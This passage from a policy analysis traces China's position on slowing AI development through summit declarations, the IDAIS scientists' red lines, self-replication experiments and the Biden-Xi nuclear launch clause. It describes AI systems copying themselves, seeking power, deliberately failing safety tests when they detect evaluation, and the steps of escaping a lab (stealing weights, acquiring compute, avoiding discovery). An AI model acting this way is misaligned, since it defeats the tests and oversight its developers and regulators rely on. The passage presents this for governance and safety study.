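The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could strangle the AI industry just as it was starting to grow, and cautioned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. Britain refused partly because, it said, the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

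Chinese state media used the American absence to China's advantage. China Daily (2025) cited analysts who thought it gave China's own governance initiative "greater relevance". *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (Gong, 2025), a comment in a Chinese state newspaper, likewise contrasted China's signature with the two refusals. China gained a favourable comparison with Washington without giving anything up. The Paris signatures are a poor measure of caution, because they would suggest that China was more willing than Britain to restrain AI, although Britain had founded the summits to discuss extreme risks and had created the first AI safety institute.

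### New Delhi, February 2026

The United States and Britain rejoined the signatories at the fourth summit. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi declaration by 21 February. China and Russia were also among them. Three days later, the total had reached 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

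The wording of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) helps explain how so many rivals could agree to it. In the text reproduced by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, the word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "risk" and "safety" never appear. Countries "take note of" a charter for spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that others can copy, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook for training workers. The nearest thing to a warning is in the section on security, where the signatories agree that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". They then endorse industry-led voluntary measures and a shared library of technical tools and benchmarks.

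The New Delhi declaration is voluntary, and its promises are mostly about spreading AI faster. The signatories want wide adoption, cheaper access and more computing infrastructure for research. They are also concerned about energy, and their remedy is more efficient AI systems. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits around the world. Only 27 months earlier, the Bletchley signatories, including China and the United States, had described some of those hazards as potentially catastrophic.

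France and India set the agendas and the United States had turned against regulation, so China was not the main cause of this shift. The G7, to which China does not belong, moved in a similar direction. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that G7 leaders left their own reporting framework for AI developers out of their texts when they met at Évian in June 2026. But the Chinese speech at New Delhi shows no sign that Beijing resisted the change. Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, mentioned "risks and challenges" that countries must face together, then stressed international help with building AI capacity and support for AI development in the Global South. This account of the speech comes from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, I-AIIG (2026), whose vice dean, Liang Zheng, served as the Chinese expert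 in one of the summit's working groups and made detailed recommendations on its final documents.

### What the signatures commit China to

The table applies the five questions from the opening section to the three declarations China endorsed, the ministers' statement it did not sign, and Zhipu's promises.

| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Company commitments 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
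|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's part | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Zhipu.ai joined | Signed | Endorsed |
| Binding? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Names a threshold? | No | Plans to identify some | Each company sets its own | No | No |
| Binds both sides equally? | Same wording, but policies may differ by country | No, China is outside | Same wording, different thresholds | No, the US is outside | Same wording |
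| Can the other side check it? | No | Partly: members plan shared testing guidelines | Partly: companies publish frameworks but may keep details for their home governments | No | No |
| Would keeping it cost China anything? | Very little | Nothing, since it did not sign | Possibly a model, for Zhipu | Nothing | Nothing |

China's signatures on the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations are little evidence of whether it would slow AI development if others did. The signatories agreed only to study risks together, write their own policies and take note of some voluntary projects. A Chinese leadership that had privately decided never to accept a slowdown could have signed all three without changing its plans, and one eager for a mutual slowdown would have signed as well. The same is true of the American signatures at Bletchley and New Delhi.

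It is also unclear how far signing general principles affects conduct. The Paris signatories called for AI that is "human rights based". Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, told Henshall in 2023 that China's use of computer vision for surveillance at home ran "perhaps somewhat counter" to values in international agreements it had signed. Governments of all kinds fall short of such language. The wording is vague enough that this is hard to prove, and a limit on training would need to be much more exact.

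China's absence from the one government text that looked ahead to thresholds, at Seoul, is some evidence against it, but it is weak. Beijing stayed out of a single statement, for reasons it may never have made public, at a summit whose hosts had kept it out of the leaders' session. Its speeches at the two summits are slightly stronger evidence. Wu defended every country's right to develop AI and Chen asked for AI capacity in more countries, but neither argued for slowing the frontier. A country could want poorer states to have today's models while those at the frontier delay more advanced ones, but the delegations did not propose that combination.

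### What attendance and shared science may have changed

The best argument for taking the signatures seriously is their effect inside China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It credits Bletchley and an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI, both of which involved high-level figures from China's AI community, with helping to make safety a legitimate potential policy priority there. Scientists who had seemed eccentric could now cite a text their own government had signed. Chinese and Western scientists had also met separately just before the Bletchley summit.

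China's attendance had at least one institutional result. The China AI Safety and Development Association made its debut at the Paris summit, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). A year later, a Tsinghua researcher travelled with the Chinese delegation to New Delhi and took part in an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety, although the summit declaration did not address the subject. Such contacts give both sides people who know each other and have discussed the same problems. Negotiators would need such people if their governments ever wanted a deal, though the contacts do not limit anyone's training runs.

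The Bletchley declaration also gave American and Chinese officials shared terms from which they could start a negotiation. By endorsing it, China accepted a definition of frontier AI, a distinction between misuse and unintended loss of control, and the idea that developers of unusually powerful systems have special duties. Shared terms help because arms talks often stall over definitions. The Geneva group took years to agree even on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. But later declarations used less of the Bletchley vocabulary, and by New Delhi governments had dropped most of it.

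Some of the specialists Henshall interviewed in 2023 disagreed about how much weight to give any of this. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported despite their hostility. The treaty suggests that rivals can cooperate, but it is a weaker precedent for restraint because it mainly stopped other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and left the two superpowers free to keep building their own. An AI slowdown would have to limit the leading countries themselves.

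Drexel was more doubtful. He said that American diplomats often complain that China subordinates common problems such as climate change to its rivalry with the United States, and he suggested that joining safety discussions might at least give Beijing time to develop its own AI. He also thought China might cooperate more if its leaders came to believe that export controls made it impossible to keep pace with American AI, since they could then push for strict international safety rules to hold the Americans back. Nothing in the later summit texts or speeches looks like such a push. Either China's leaders do not think they are that far behind, or they do but have not responded as Drexel suggested they might.

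The summits' most lasting joint product is the International AI Safety Report. It began at Bletchley, where the countries attending, including China, agreed to support an independent review of the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) describes that review. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report, and academics write it with advice from a panel of experts representing the participating countries. An interim edition came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Yi Zeng represented China on the panel for the full edition, so China stayed involved in the report after declining to sign the ministers' statement in Seoul.

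The report could be more useful for a future agreement than any of the declarations. Two governments cannot set a threshold for dangerous capabilities unless they roughly agree on which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Findings that a Chinese expert has reviewed are harder for Beijing to dismiss as an American pretext for holding China back, and that expert can raise Chinese objections before publication. The governments at Bletchley ruled out policy recommendations from the start. This made the project easier to join, but it also means that China has not endorsed any particular remedy by taking part.

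The International AI Safety Report would be of little use for checking compliance. Bengio's panel summarises existing research and does not inspect laboratories, so it depends largely on what developers and outside scientists choose to publish. If a company in China or the United States trained a more powerful model in secret, the panel would probably learn of it no sooner than anyone else.

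## Red lines endorsed by Chinese scientists, 2023 to 2026

The day before the Bletchley summit opened, a group of Chinese and Western scientists publicly called for far stricter rules than the summit would produce. They had met that October at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened it: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. By April 2026 participants had met five times and issued a joint statement each time. The dialogues are close to what diplomats call Track 2 talks, which are held between private experts, and their statements do not bind any government.

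### Ditchley, October 2023

The signatories at Ditchley recommended "clear red lines" but did not yet name them. They wanted any AI system that crossed one shut down immediately, along with all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would stay within the lines. Governments would monitor large data centres, require independent audits and keep a compulsory register of models above a certain capability. The text appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded.

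The Chinese version is blunter than the English in two places. The signatories wrote in English that they believed AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but in Chinese they wrote that it will. Developers "should" demonstrate safety to the regulators' satisfaction in the English version, but must do so to obtain approval in the Chinese. Evidently nobody softened the text for readers in Beijing, though a translator may have introduced both differences by accident.

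The scientists wanted the register to include open-source copies of powerful models. A day later at Bletchley, Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui called for open-source sharing, which would make such a register very hard to keep.

### The five Beijing red lines, March 2024

Participants in the second dialogue, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, named five red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents them as a first list, which later meetings would extend.

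The first red line is that an AI system must not be able to copy or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes building a new system of similar or greater ability. A model would cross the line if it could start a working copy of itself on another machine without human help, and so would an agent that could design and train its own successor unaided. Because the rule concerns what a system is able to do, a model could break it without ever having tried to do these things.

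The rule on power-seeking concerns conduct instead. An AI system should not act to "unduly increase its power and influence". If a company used an agent to sort its email and the agent gave itself control of the payroll, most people would say it had broken the rule. Milder cases are harder to judge, because a useful agent often needs new permissions and the signatories did not say who decides when it has too many.

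Under the third red line, no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. One way to test for such an increase is to give the same design task to two groups of people, one with the model and one with only a search engine. If the group with the model gets much further, the model has crossed the line. The signatories put no figure on "substantially", so how much further is a matter of judgement.

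The red line on cyberattacks rules out AI systems that can carry out attacks on their own and cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. It would cover an agent that, given only a hospital's name, could break into its network and lock the patient records, but not a model that wrote some of the code for a human attacker, even if that code was very useful.

Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines. A model would cross this line if it reliably recognised when it was being tested and deliberately failed the questions on hacking. The results of the hacking test would then be worthless, which is why the other prohibitions depend on this one.

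Like other bans on capabilities, the list would eventually require any government enforcing it to restrict the training of stronger models. Nothing the Chinese government had signed by then, or has signed since at the AI summits, would require this.

The signatories also described how to enforce the list. Each country would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show, by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross a line. International auditors would then assess each country's regulations, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets for their AI. The arrangement would be reciprocal, because Chinese and American companies would face the same penalty for the same failure. The penalty would put less pressure on China and the United States than on most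 other countries, since each has a huge home market.

### Venice, Shanghai and London

In Venice in September 2024, the participants turned to verification. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) adds an early-warning threshold below each red line, a capability level at which a model may be approaching the line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training, which would in effect pause training of that one model until the experts agreed.

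The Venice statement is also the only one in the series to explain how states might check on each other. The signatories wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for research into methods that would let one state confirm another's declarations about large training runs without learning its secrets. They mentioned independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. An international body would set the standards. Dong Ting of Tsinghua has since made a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, asking scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out independent checks that do not expose trade secrets or a model's weights.

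The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was mainly about deception. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories said that some existing AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' safety efforts. This nearly amounts to saying that someone had built a system that crossed the Beijing red line on deception, though that line covers only systems that mislead people consistently. The signatories called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate verification.

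The Shanghai rules about actions are easier for a developer to accept than the Beijing rules about abilities, because a laboratory could keep making its models more capable as long as it could prevent them from misbehaving. It is unclear whether the Shanghai signatories meant to relax the earlier demand, but a government that disliked slowdowns would prefer their version.

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, and its participants wrote about misuse by criminals and terrorists. The full text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), on preventing large-scale harm to society from AI-driven attacks. The signatories predicted that groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They warned that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major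 operating system and browser, and that some could carry out operations that had once taken specialists weeks.

On a plain reading, systems like these are at or over the Beijing line on cyberattacks. Ditchley's rule would have required shutting them down, but the London signatories did not call for that. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to set those thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The delay would give defenders time to repair the flaws a model had found, but its developer could train the next model in the meantime.

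The signatories of the London text gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination and regarded delay as especially important for open models, whose release nobody can reverse. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, so a binding rule of this kind would burden them more than it would burden American companies that sell access to closed models. Yao and Zhang still signed it, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

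Export controls, which Chinese officials have regularly objected to, do not appear in the Ditchley, Beijing, Venice or London texts. Leaving them out probably made it easier for the scientists to agree, but negotiators for the two governments could not avoid the subject so easily.

### Who signed, and who did not

The table shows the best-connected Chinese signatories of the first four statements and of the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025.

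| Signatory | Position and links to the state | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | Global Call 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Turing Award winner and Tsinghua dean; helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua professor, former president of Baidu | Yes | Yes | Lists differ | Yes | Yes |
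| Xue Lan | Tsinghua dean, outside adviser to the State Council (China's cabinet) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yi Zeng | Researcher at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, former member of a UN advisory body on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fu Ying | Former vice-minister of foreign affairs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not among the names displayed |

Whether Zhang signed in Venice is uncertain. IDAIS leaves him off its list, but FAR.AI, an American research group that has supported the series, lists him as a signatory on its page about the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

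Fu Ying is the only one of the five to have held high government office, and she signed after leaving it. No serving Chinese minister or senior Party official appears on any of the four lists. The signatories closest to the bureaucracy are Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai. Both work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that tests AI systems and helps write Chinese standards.

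A few people from Chinese AI companies also signed. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, endorsed the Beijing red lines. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, and a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun signed in Shanghai. The four lists include nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot, which are among the companies whose models a slowdown would affect most. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory, although two of his researchers are. The leading American laboratories are also poorly represented. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but the lists include nobody from OpenAI or Google.

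### The Global Call and its deadline

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a think tank, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. The *Global Call* urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations now support it. The Chinese organisations include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Yi Zeng heads, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.

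Unlike the Beijing statement, the Global Call does not say where the lines should be. Its organisers give examples, some about uses, such as AI control of nuclear launches, and some about the systems themselves, such as self-replication. A signatory could therefore support the appeal while opposing all limits on model capabilities. Z.ai's signature commits it to less than its chief executive's signature in Beijing in 2024 might suggest.

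The organisers hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit, define them more fully in Geneva in July 2026 and open treaty negotiations by December. The New Delhi declaration did not mention risk. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes an expert meeting that followed up on the appeal, where not everyone agreed on the proposed red lines.

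By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the campaign wanted. In September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still asking for common limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’ as nations compete*, 2026). On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The next day, a General Assembly committee approved a much milder Russian draft about the UN's role in discussing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Countries that cannot agree on where to discuss AI will not agree on a treaty with enforcement within weeks.

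China does not seem to have taken advantage of the campaign. The organisers say that diplomats from more than twenty countries have engaged with them, but they do not name China or the United States among the governments represented at their workshops. They do count Premier Li Qiang among the leaders who have supported "binding international guardrails". This overstates what Li is known to have said. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about the World AI Conference in Shanghai, summarises his speech there as a call for wider consensus on balancing development and safety, and for human control of AI. Li's full remarks were never published, but the official summary contains no proposal for binding limits.

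### A ban on superintelligence, and "better slow than sorry"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement that came closer to demanding a slowdown. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

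These conditions concern science and public opinion but do not include reciprocity, so a country that followed the statement literally would hold back even if its rival went ahead, which few governments would do. The statement also does not specify how far short of superintelligence a company must stop, so a laboratory could still train its next model if it believed the model would not be superintelligent.

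Yi Zeng discussed superintelligence with Peng Fei, a commentator at *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Daily published English excerpts in February 2026 as *Superintelligence development*, subtitled "Better slow than sorry". Zeng said that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, and that the current method of training models on human feedback would probably fail for such systems. He wanted countries with advanced AI, which would include China, to accept a greater duty to prevent reckless development where no rules exist. He concluded that it was better "to slow down a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety".

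China Daily noted that the views were not necessarily its own. Still, a commentator from the Party's main newspaper conducted the interview and a state newspaper ran it under a headline in favour of slowing down, so editors evidently did not consider the subject forbidden. The published excerpts are cautious. In them, Zeng did not repeat the call for a prohibition, propose a date or a threshold, or say that China should slow down first. He praised Beijing's governance initiative and wanted the world to adopt it. In earlier academic work, Zeng, Guan and colleagues had argued for red lines that constrain both advanced AI and the people and organisations responsible for it.

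Xue Lan went about as far in *People's Daily* in July 2026. He mentioned, in Pekingnology's translation, that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time "to hit the pause button". Asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not answer directly but described how AI might go on improving itself without engineers, a stage he said "must be avoided". He may have been unsure, or reluctant to recommend a policy the leadership had not adopted. He also said there was little reason at present to expect more from the United States on AI governance.

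### Measuring a red line

Enforcing a rule against self-replication requires a test of which AI systems can copy themselves. Xudong Pan, who later signed the Shanghai statement, published such a test with three colleagues at Fudan University in December 2024. They connected two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, to software that let each model plan and run commands on a computer. They told each model to copy itself and gave it no further help. A trial succeeded only if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

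The Llama system copied itself in 50 percent of trials and the Qwen system in 90 percent. Pan and his colleagues concluded that AI had already crossed the red line. They found this more alarming because both models were weaker than the flagship systems of OpenAI and Google, which those companies had rated at the lowest risk level for self-replication. In March 2025 the group reported that 11 of the 32 systems it tested could copy themselves. Some ran on models of only 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer.

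This is probably not what most people fear when they hear of self-replicating AI. The researchers asked the model to copy itself, and it already had access to its own files. Ordinary programs can copy files, and computer viruses do so without permission. To escape from a company, a model would have to steal its own weights from a guarded server, obtain money or computing power, and avoid discovery afterwards. RepliBench, a set of tests that Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, covers these steps separately. The institute found that the models of the time could do many of them but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

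The wording of the Beijing statement makes the result hard to classify. A system crosses the line if it can copy itself without human "approval and assistance". The Fudan systems had approval, since the researchers had told them to copy themselves, but they needed no assistance. They crossed the line if a system must have both to stay within it. But the signatories may have meant a model that copies itself against its owner's wishes, which the experiment did not test. Two governments bound by a treaty with this wording could disagree about whether the same trial had violated it.

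In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework to make such judgements more systematic. It sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the yellow line, an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. According to Concordia AI, the framework covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. These include four of the five Beijing subjects. The fifth, power-seeking, has no category of its own, perhaps because "unduly" is hard to measure.

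The laboratory and its partners then tested 18 leading models and found that none had crossed a red line. No model reached even the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models reached it for manipulation, and some of the models that reason at length reached it for self-replication and deception. The testers could not rule out that most models were over the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. An updated report in February 2026 added a harder self-replication test, in which the system has limited resources.

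Within a few months, two groups of researchers in Shanghai disagreed on whether AI had crossed the red line on self-replication, because they had set the line in different places. Pan's group counted any working copy that a system made unaided, while the laboratory kept its red line for more dangerous performance and treated less dangerous performance as a warning. Neither choice is wrong, but a government that wanted to avoid a halt would prefer the laboratory's. The models have changed a great deal since then, and the hacking results in particular seem inconsistent with what the London signatories wrote nine months later.

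The framework matters for a slowdown because a Chinese state-backed laboratory has written down a condition under which a developer should stop. It resembles the promise Zhipu made at Seoul but describes the tests in more detail. It is just as voluntary, and the laboratory that would have to stop helped choose the threshold.

### How much influence the scientists have

The scientists have access to senior officials. After the Beijing dialogue they presented the red lines to officials who, according to the organisers' account on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page, "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", though officials can express enthusiasm to famous foreign guests without committing to anything. In July 2025 Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who had signed the Shanghai statement, met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members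 of the Politburo. Concordia AI thinks it likely that Hinton raised loss of control with Chinese officials on that trip, but the official readouts do not specify which risks they discussed.

Concern about losing control of AI is not confined to Chinese scientists who attend meetings with foreigners. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he told the World AI Conference that AI in charge of its own training might exceed "the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that countries which rushed to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would weaken human oversight. It is not public whether he told the Politburo the same thing, but the leadership had chosen to hear from someone with these worries.

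Some official language has moved towards that of the scientists. Six months after the Beijing statement, China's safety framework of September 2024 listed self-replication and power-seeking among its long-term hazards. Given the timing, the signatories may have persuaded the drafters, but both groups could have taken the ideas from the same international literature. Officials have also given some support to the institutions where the scientists work. The Carnegie Endowment found in June 2025 that the China AI Safety and Development Association was meant partly to advise the government. A month later Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under the planning agency, publicly confirmed that the association's founders had the government's support.

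Huo also praised Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law," under which AI safety should improve in proportion to AI capability. Applied strictly, the law would require a laboratory whose safety work had fallen behind to pause capability work until safety caught up. Neither man appears to have drawn that conclusion, and most officials would probably read the phrase as encouragement to spend more on safety.

Some evidence suggests that the scientists have not had much influence on the government, which uses their vocabulary but leaves out their prohibitions, as in the September 2024 framework. Two months after the Beijing dialogue, China did not sign the ministerial statement in Seoul that anticipated setting thresholds. In the same month that its staff signed in Shanghai, CAICT updated a set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. According to Concordia AI, the new version asks companies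 to prevent risks in "frontier fields" without defining the term, and sets no threshold at which a company must stop.

Governments generally want something different from AI diplomacy than the scientists do. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's Geneva dialogue of July 2026. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. China has made capacity-building central to its diplomacy, so leading on limits, as scientists might ask it to do, would disappoint some of the countries it is courting.

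The IDAIS signatories are also a selected group, because the organisers invited people who were willing to discuss extreme risks. The lists therefore cannot show what most Chinese AI researchers think. Zhu Songchun, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is on none of the four lists. He belongs to the national committee of China's top political advisory body, and his links to the state are at least as formal as Yao's. In remarks translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he stressed independence of thought and national confidence as the basis for innovation. Other Chinese experts rejected a slowdown outright in December 2026.

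Beijing could have stopped its academics from signing if it found the red lines offensive, but it has let them continue for three years. It may tolerate the statements because they are useful. They give foreigners respected Chinese colleagues to talk to, and they place no burden on the government, which remains free to ignore them. The work has also continued inside China. *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* (Zhang, 2026) describes a project that Chinese and American scholars, among others, helped launch in January 2026 to build international consensus on guardrails.

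If China's leaders ever decided to negotiate limits on AI capabilities, they would have advisers who have spent years working on the details with Western counterparts, and draft language that some of those advisers have already signed. The officials who would make that decision have so far explicitly banned AI control over something much narrower, the launch of nuclear weapons.

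## Human control over nuclear launch, 2023 to 2025

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told PBS that the agreement took nearly a year to negotiate. China gave up very little by accepting it, but for much of that year Beijing had been unwilling to discuss nuclear weapons with Washington at all.

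### Woodside and Geneva

Earlier in 2023, Sullivan had suggested that the nuclear powers could require "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment" of their weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. His suggestion was broader than what the two presidents said at Lima, where they mentioned only the launch decision. Command and control also includes the sensors and communications that leaders depend on.

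Biden and Xi discussed AI at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Xinhua's brief official notice, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), announced government talks on AI without specifying their subject. American officials recalled in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) that both leaders had wanted government experts to address "the risks associated with advanced AI systems".

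Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation to the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to the Chinese readout as translated by Geopolitechs. Since the ministry's arms control department normally handles AI, the choice of Yang suggests Beijing saw the meeting largely as a matter of relations with Washington. His delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency, the internet regulator and the Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its armed forces or defence ministry.

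PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported the day after the talks that the Americans had complained about "misuse of AI" by China, and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressure". The Chinese delegation also wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Neither side's readout mentions nuclear weapons, although twelve days before the talks Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, had called human control over them "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior". Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* quotes Dean and reports that, on the eve of the talks, an American spokesperson would not confirm that nuclear command would be a priority.

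The Carnegie Endowment blames mismatched expectations for how little followed. In its account, American technical experts came for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks and met Chinese foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. This probably overstates the difference, because the Chinese delegation included the agencies that regulate and plan AI at home. But a diplomat led the delegation, and it was evidently concerned about chips. Carnegie also notes that in 2024 Washington rejected the idea of "chips for safety", which meant easing export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Without that trade, Beijing had less reason to want a second meeting.

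A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, warned that the two governments could not fully separate AI from the rest of their relationship. It expected export controls to remain a source of friction.

### The suspended arms control talks

Talks between China and the United States about nuclear weapons themselves went worse. They resumed briefly in November 2023 but soon stalled, and a senior American official complained publicly about China's lack of response, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

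The suspension matters for any future agreement to slow AI development. China broke off talks about a danger to both countries because of an unrelated dispute. If two governments had to meet regularly to check each other's data centres, either could break off the meetings in the same way, and the checks would stop when relations were worst.

Four months after the suspension, though, Xi accepted the sentence on nuclear launch. He may have found it easier to accept than arms control because it did not require China to disclose or limit the number of its warheads. The two governments had evidently kept talking in private. CEPA's *China, the US and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, called their contacts on the subject surprisingly detailed.

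### What each government published after Lima

The presidents did not sign a joint document. The American account is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts in English on 17 November. The main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is timestamped 08:28. The ministry's spokesperson released the second, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), about three and a half hours later.

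| Clause | American readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past talks on AI | "Candid and constructive" | Same | Same |
| Risks of AI systems | The presidents affirmed the need to address them | Absent | The presidents affirmed the need to deal with them |
| AI safety | Improve it | Absent | "Make AI safer" |
| International cooperation, and AI for good | Included | Included | Included |
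| Nuclear weapons | The presidents "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision to use them | Same, except that they "stressed" the need | Same as the American readout |
| Military AI | Weigh the risks carefully and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Weigh the risks seriously and adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude" |

The ministry left several clauses out of its first version but published all of them the same day, so comparing only the two main readouts would give the false impression that Beijing had refused to acknowledge the risks of AI. The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang for Xinhua omits the same clauses, so people in China who read only that report learned about the nuclear promise but not about the two presidents' caution on military AI. The reason for the omissions is unclear. Officials may have thought the longer list mattered mainly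 to foreigners, or they may simply have shortened it.

The Chinese wording of the nuclear clause is also slightly ambiguous. It can mean that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two countries should uphold a decision that humans control the weapons' use. The ministry's English version supports the first reading, and nobody seems to have attached importance to the second.

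Other parts of the readouts show a wider disagreement. Xi named four "red lines" for the relationship, including China's right to development. He said neither country should deprive the other of that right in order to "maintain its leading status". Biden said the United States would continue to prevent its advanced technologies from being used to undermine its security. Any American proposal to slow AI development would have to overcome Xi's objection.

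### From early warning to the launch order

The sentence does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", but its place in a paragraph about AI makes the intention clear. The presidents protected a single step in a longer process and did not list the uses of AI that they meant to exclude.

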